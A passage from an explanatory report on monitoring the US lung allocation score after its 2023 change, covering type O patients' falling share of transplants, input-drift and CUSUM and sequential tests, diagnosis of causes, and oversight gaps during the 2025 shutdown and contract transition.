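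### Why the comparisons revealed more than the count

Transplants to patients of all other blood types rose from 364 to 503 over the same three months. Type O patients' share of transplants fell by 10.4 percentage points from 45.8%, and they would have received 81 more transplants if it had not fallen. The drop is four standard errors, which would occur by chance about once in 18,000 tries. A share is also unaffected by changes in the total number of transplants, such as an increase in a month with more donations.

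The share of type O donors' lungs that went to type O patients also fell, from 86.3% to 67.5%, a difference of about six standard errors. Type O patients can receive only type O lungs, so these percentages imply about 357 transplants from type O donors before the change and 409 after it. Type O patients received fewer lungs even though the supply had grown by about 15%, so a shortage of type O donors can't explain the drop.

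The count itself was more informative because the simulator had forecast a rise in the type O transplant rate. If it had forecast 10% more transplants, the shortfall would have been 63, or about 2.5 standard errors.

Analysts can also use a forecast to decide which comparisons to check. The three-month report compared dozens of groups, and even 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The committee had chosen in advance to monitor transplants by blood type.

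Without a forecast, analysts can also mistake an intended effect for a failure. Patients aged 65 and over received 283 transplants before the change and 257 after it, and their share fell by about 3.6 standard errors, almost as clear a change as the one for type O. But the new score counts expected survival over five years instead of one, so a shift towards younger patients may follow from the committee's objective.

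### Tests for changed inputs

The earliest possible warning comes from data on the patients and donors. Analysts can compare the share of each blood type in the current data with its share in the data used to fit the policy. For a quantity such as age, they commonly use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A system that tests 20 inputs every month at the 5% level will raise about one false alarm a month.

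Such a test can detect smaller changes when there are more people. With 1,700 candidates in each period, about the size of the lung list, it has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 4.8 percentage points in the type O share. With 50,000 in each period, it has the same chance of detecting a change of 0.9 points, so on a very long list it will often detect changes too small to matter.

If many more patients join who would rank too low to receive an organ under any sensible policy, the inputs can change a lot without affecting any allocation. Harm can also occur without any change in inputs. The mix of blood types on the lung list was about the same before and after March 2023, so a test for a change in that mix would have found nothing while type O patients were losing transplants. Lyden and colleagues' data show that the type O share later grew. A test would almost certainly have detected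 this growth, but only after the policy had improved for these patients.

Tests on inputs are therefore best used to decide when to rerun the simulator. They are most useful for features that clinicians control. For instance, a jump in balloon pump use is a reason to check whether the pump still indicates urgency.

### Charts and tests that run continuously

A quarterly report wastes time if a problem is obvious after a month. The CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up shortfalls that are too small to stand out in any one week. Let σ be the standard deviation of the weekly count. The running total C starts at zero, and each week the analyst calculates

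new C = the larger of 0 and C + (expected − actual)/σ − 0.5

The 0.5 is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up, and the chart raises an alarm when C passes 5. In spring 2023 there were about 60 lung transplants a week. At the old share, type O patients would have received about 27.5 of them, with a standard deviation of 3.9, but they received 21.2 on average. If the shortfall had been the same every week, C would have risen by about 1.1 a week and passed 5 in the fifth week, in mid-April. Even with a month's delay in the data, the alarm would have come about two months before the committee saw its first report.

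With these settings, a chart that watches for both rises and falls raises a false alarm about once every 465 weeks, or nine years. That figure assumes analysts know the normal share exactly, but the 45.8% estimate comes from only 672 transplants and has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the normal share were actually 44.2%, false alarms would come about every 139 weeks, so designers should estimate the normal share from several years of records.

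Ordinary tests are not suitable for constant checking because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who applies a 5% test after each of five equal batches of data has about a 14% chance of a false alarm, rising to about 25% after 20 batches. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running ratio. In the lung example, the ratio compares how probable the transplants so far would be if the type O share had fallen to 40% with how probable they would be if it were still 45.8%. The ratio starts at 1. Each transplant to a type O patient multiplies it by 0.873, and each transplant to anyone else multiplies it by 1.108. If nothing has changed, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks it.

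With the actual totals of 276 and 503, the ratio would have ended the quarter at about a million. On average it would have passed 20 after about 170 transplants, in the third week. But the ratio keeps falling while nothing is wrong, which delays detection of a later failure. If the same drop in the type O share had come after a normal year, the ratio would have needed about 23 weeks to pass 20, while the CUSUM chart would still have needed about five because it never falls below zero. However, a CUSUM chart that runs for long enough is certain to raise a false alarm. The sequential test therefore suits the first months of a new policy, and the chart suits a policy that has been in use for years.

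### Finding the cause

An alarm shows only that something differs from what analysts expected. To find out what, they can first rerun the simulator with the patients and donors who actually arrived. If it now reproduces the poor results, the population or the supply has changed and the rest of the model still works. The simulator behind the first lung score would have failed this check, because with the same mix of patients and more type O lungs it would still have predicted a rise.

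Next, analysts replace the simulator's assumed behaviour with recorded behaviour, including refusals, exception requests and departures from the match run. If the simulated results then agree with the real ones, practice has shifted. If not, the program probably contains a mistake. Analysts can look for allocations that could never happen. For example, counting simulated transplants from type A donors to type O patients would have revealed the lung error before anyone used the score.

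The lung committee tried to separate such causes on 14 October 2025, when it discussed why type O patients still had the lowest transplant rate. According to the OPTN minutes, patients of every blood type were receiving transplants faster than before March 2023, but type O patients had gained least. One possible cause was out-of-sequence allocation. Type O patients received 87% of type O donors' lungs when staff followed the match run and 78% when they did not. If about 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence, as in 2024, always following the match run would raise type O patients' overall share of these lungs from about 85.7% to 87%. Out-of-sequence allocation therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap. The simulator could not test this directly, because its developers had fitted it to records that did not distinguish in-sequence from out-of-sequence allocation.

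The reason staff were departing from the match run was harder to establish. HRSA's evidence was that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, and much less in the West. Comparing regions is better than only comparing before and after, because a national trend should have affected every region. The agency blamed the number of hospitals that staff had to contact. According to the OPTN minutes of 30 October, the number of different transplant programmes in the first 25 places had risen from about 8 to 15. But most departures happened near the top of the list, before staff had contacted many hospitals. Committee members also said that a few procurement organisations accounted for most cases.

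Staff have to give a reason each time they depart from the sequence, which should show whether the weights were responsible, but HRSA's representative called the available information poor. A member from one procurement organisation said it had allocated five lungs out of sequence that year, four because the family or the donor hospital had set a time limit and one because of a late refusal. A different score would not have prevented those. In a public comment on the new weights, published by OPTN, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation objected that the data did not clearly show that the old weights were the main cause of these departures. The objection seems right, though the regional pattern is some evidence that the old weights contributed.

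If the results match the forecast but people are still dissatisfied, the learned objective may be wrong. Analysts can then ask people to judge the policy directly by comparing its results with those of an alternative. For the first lung score, they could have asked whether people preferred the new results, with 107 more transplants and 22 fewer deaths or removals for sickness in three months, to the old ones, in which type O patients received 32 more transplants.

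### Choosing a response

The response should follow from the cause, because the wrong one can leave the fault in place.

| What the checks find | Response |
|---|---|
| The simulator reproduces the poor results once it has the current patients and donors | Search again for the best policy, with the same utility |
| It reproduces them only with the behaviour now on record | Update the model of behaviour and search again, or enforce the rules |
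| It does not reproduce them even then | Mend the simulator and search again |
| The results match the forecast, but people prefer different ones | Elicit the utility anew |
| The harm is serious and the cause is unknown | Return to the old rule while looking for the cause |

Returning to the old rule can also harm patients. The OPTN took 76 days to repair the lung score after the first report. If the score caused the whole difference between the two quarters, going back to the old rules for those 76 days would have given type O patients about 27 more transplants, but it would also have meant about 89 fewer transplants overall and about 18 more deaths or removals for sickness. It would not have restored the old conditions either, because more type O patients were waiting by then. The committee was right to keep the score and repair it, though it could judge this properly only because it had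 figures for all patients as well as for type O.

The committee planned to search again for a way to narrow the gap that remained in 2025. Its analysts varied the weight on blood type from 0% to 50% and ran 15 simulations of each policy. A higher weight narrowed the gap without raising total deaths or lengthening journeys, and a better scale narrowed it further. With the weight left at 5%, a new scale could do little, because type O patients already had the maximum points. Five weeks later, however, the board's emergency change lowered the blood type weight from 5% to 4.7%.

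A committee member asked whether the board could reverse the change if harm appeared within two months. An attendee replied that it could withdraw the policy or adjust another part of it, but nobody set a threshold for doing either. If the board had agreed beforehand on, say, a CUSUM limit for the type O share, it would not have had to argue after the figures arrived about what counted as harm.

### Who keeps watch

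Monitoring also needs staff and a budget. On 2 October 2025, during a government shutdown, the federal health department told the OPTN to do only critical work, such as matching organs and protecting patients from life-threatening risks. UNOS, which did most of the network's work under contract, said this restriction stopped some monitoring of outcomes and of new policies, including those for hearts and lungs (Axios, *Organ transplant network oversight stalled due to shutdown*, 2025; Becker's Hospital Review, *Organ transplant network faces disruption amid shutdown*). UNOS furloughed more than 90 people, about a quarter of its staff.

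The government disputed this account. A White House official denied that important activities had to stop, and the department said that risk monitoring should continue and that work on out-of-sequence allocation could go ahead with HRSA's approval. The lung committee met twice that month, so the pause was not complete. Earlier shutdowns had hardly affected the network, because hospitals' registration fees pay for most of it.

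A longer interruption followed. UNOS (2025) announced that from 30 December HRSA would pause or take over the safety, compliance and policy work done through the OPTN's committees until it had awarded new contracts. After meetings in April and May 2026, HRSA (2026) said that committees were meeting as needed on urgent matters and would resume their broader work once HRSA had chosen a contractor to support them. On 27 July 2026, HRSA awarded that contract, which includes monitoring policies after they take effect.

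The new lung weights had taken effect in May, so the first two months, when HRSA expected useful data, fell almost entirely before the contract was in place. HRSA may have watched the results itself, and the OPTN has a public dashboard for lung policy. But the committee that knew most about the score's weak points lacked its usual support.

The regular reports on the original score were due to end after three years, in spring 2026, so no scheduled report would have shown a slow drift that began in the fourth year. A CUSUM chart could cover such gaps with little effort, because it needs only each recipient's blood type and transplant date. The government kept the matching software and its technical support running throughout the shutdown, so a chart built into that system could have kept raising alarms, although someone would still have had to investigate them.
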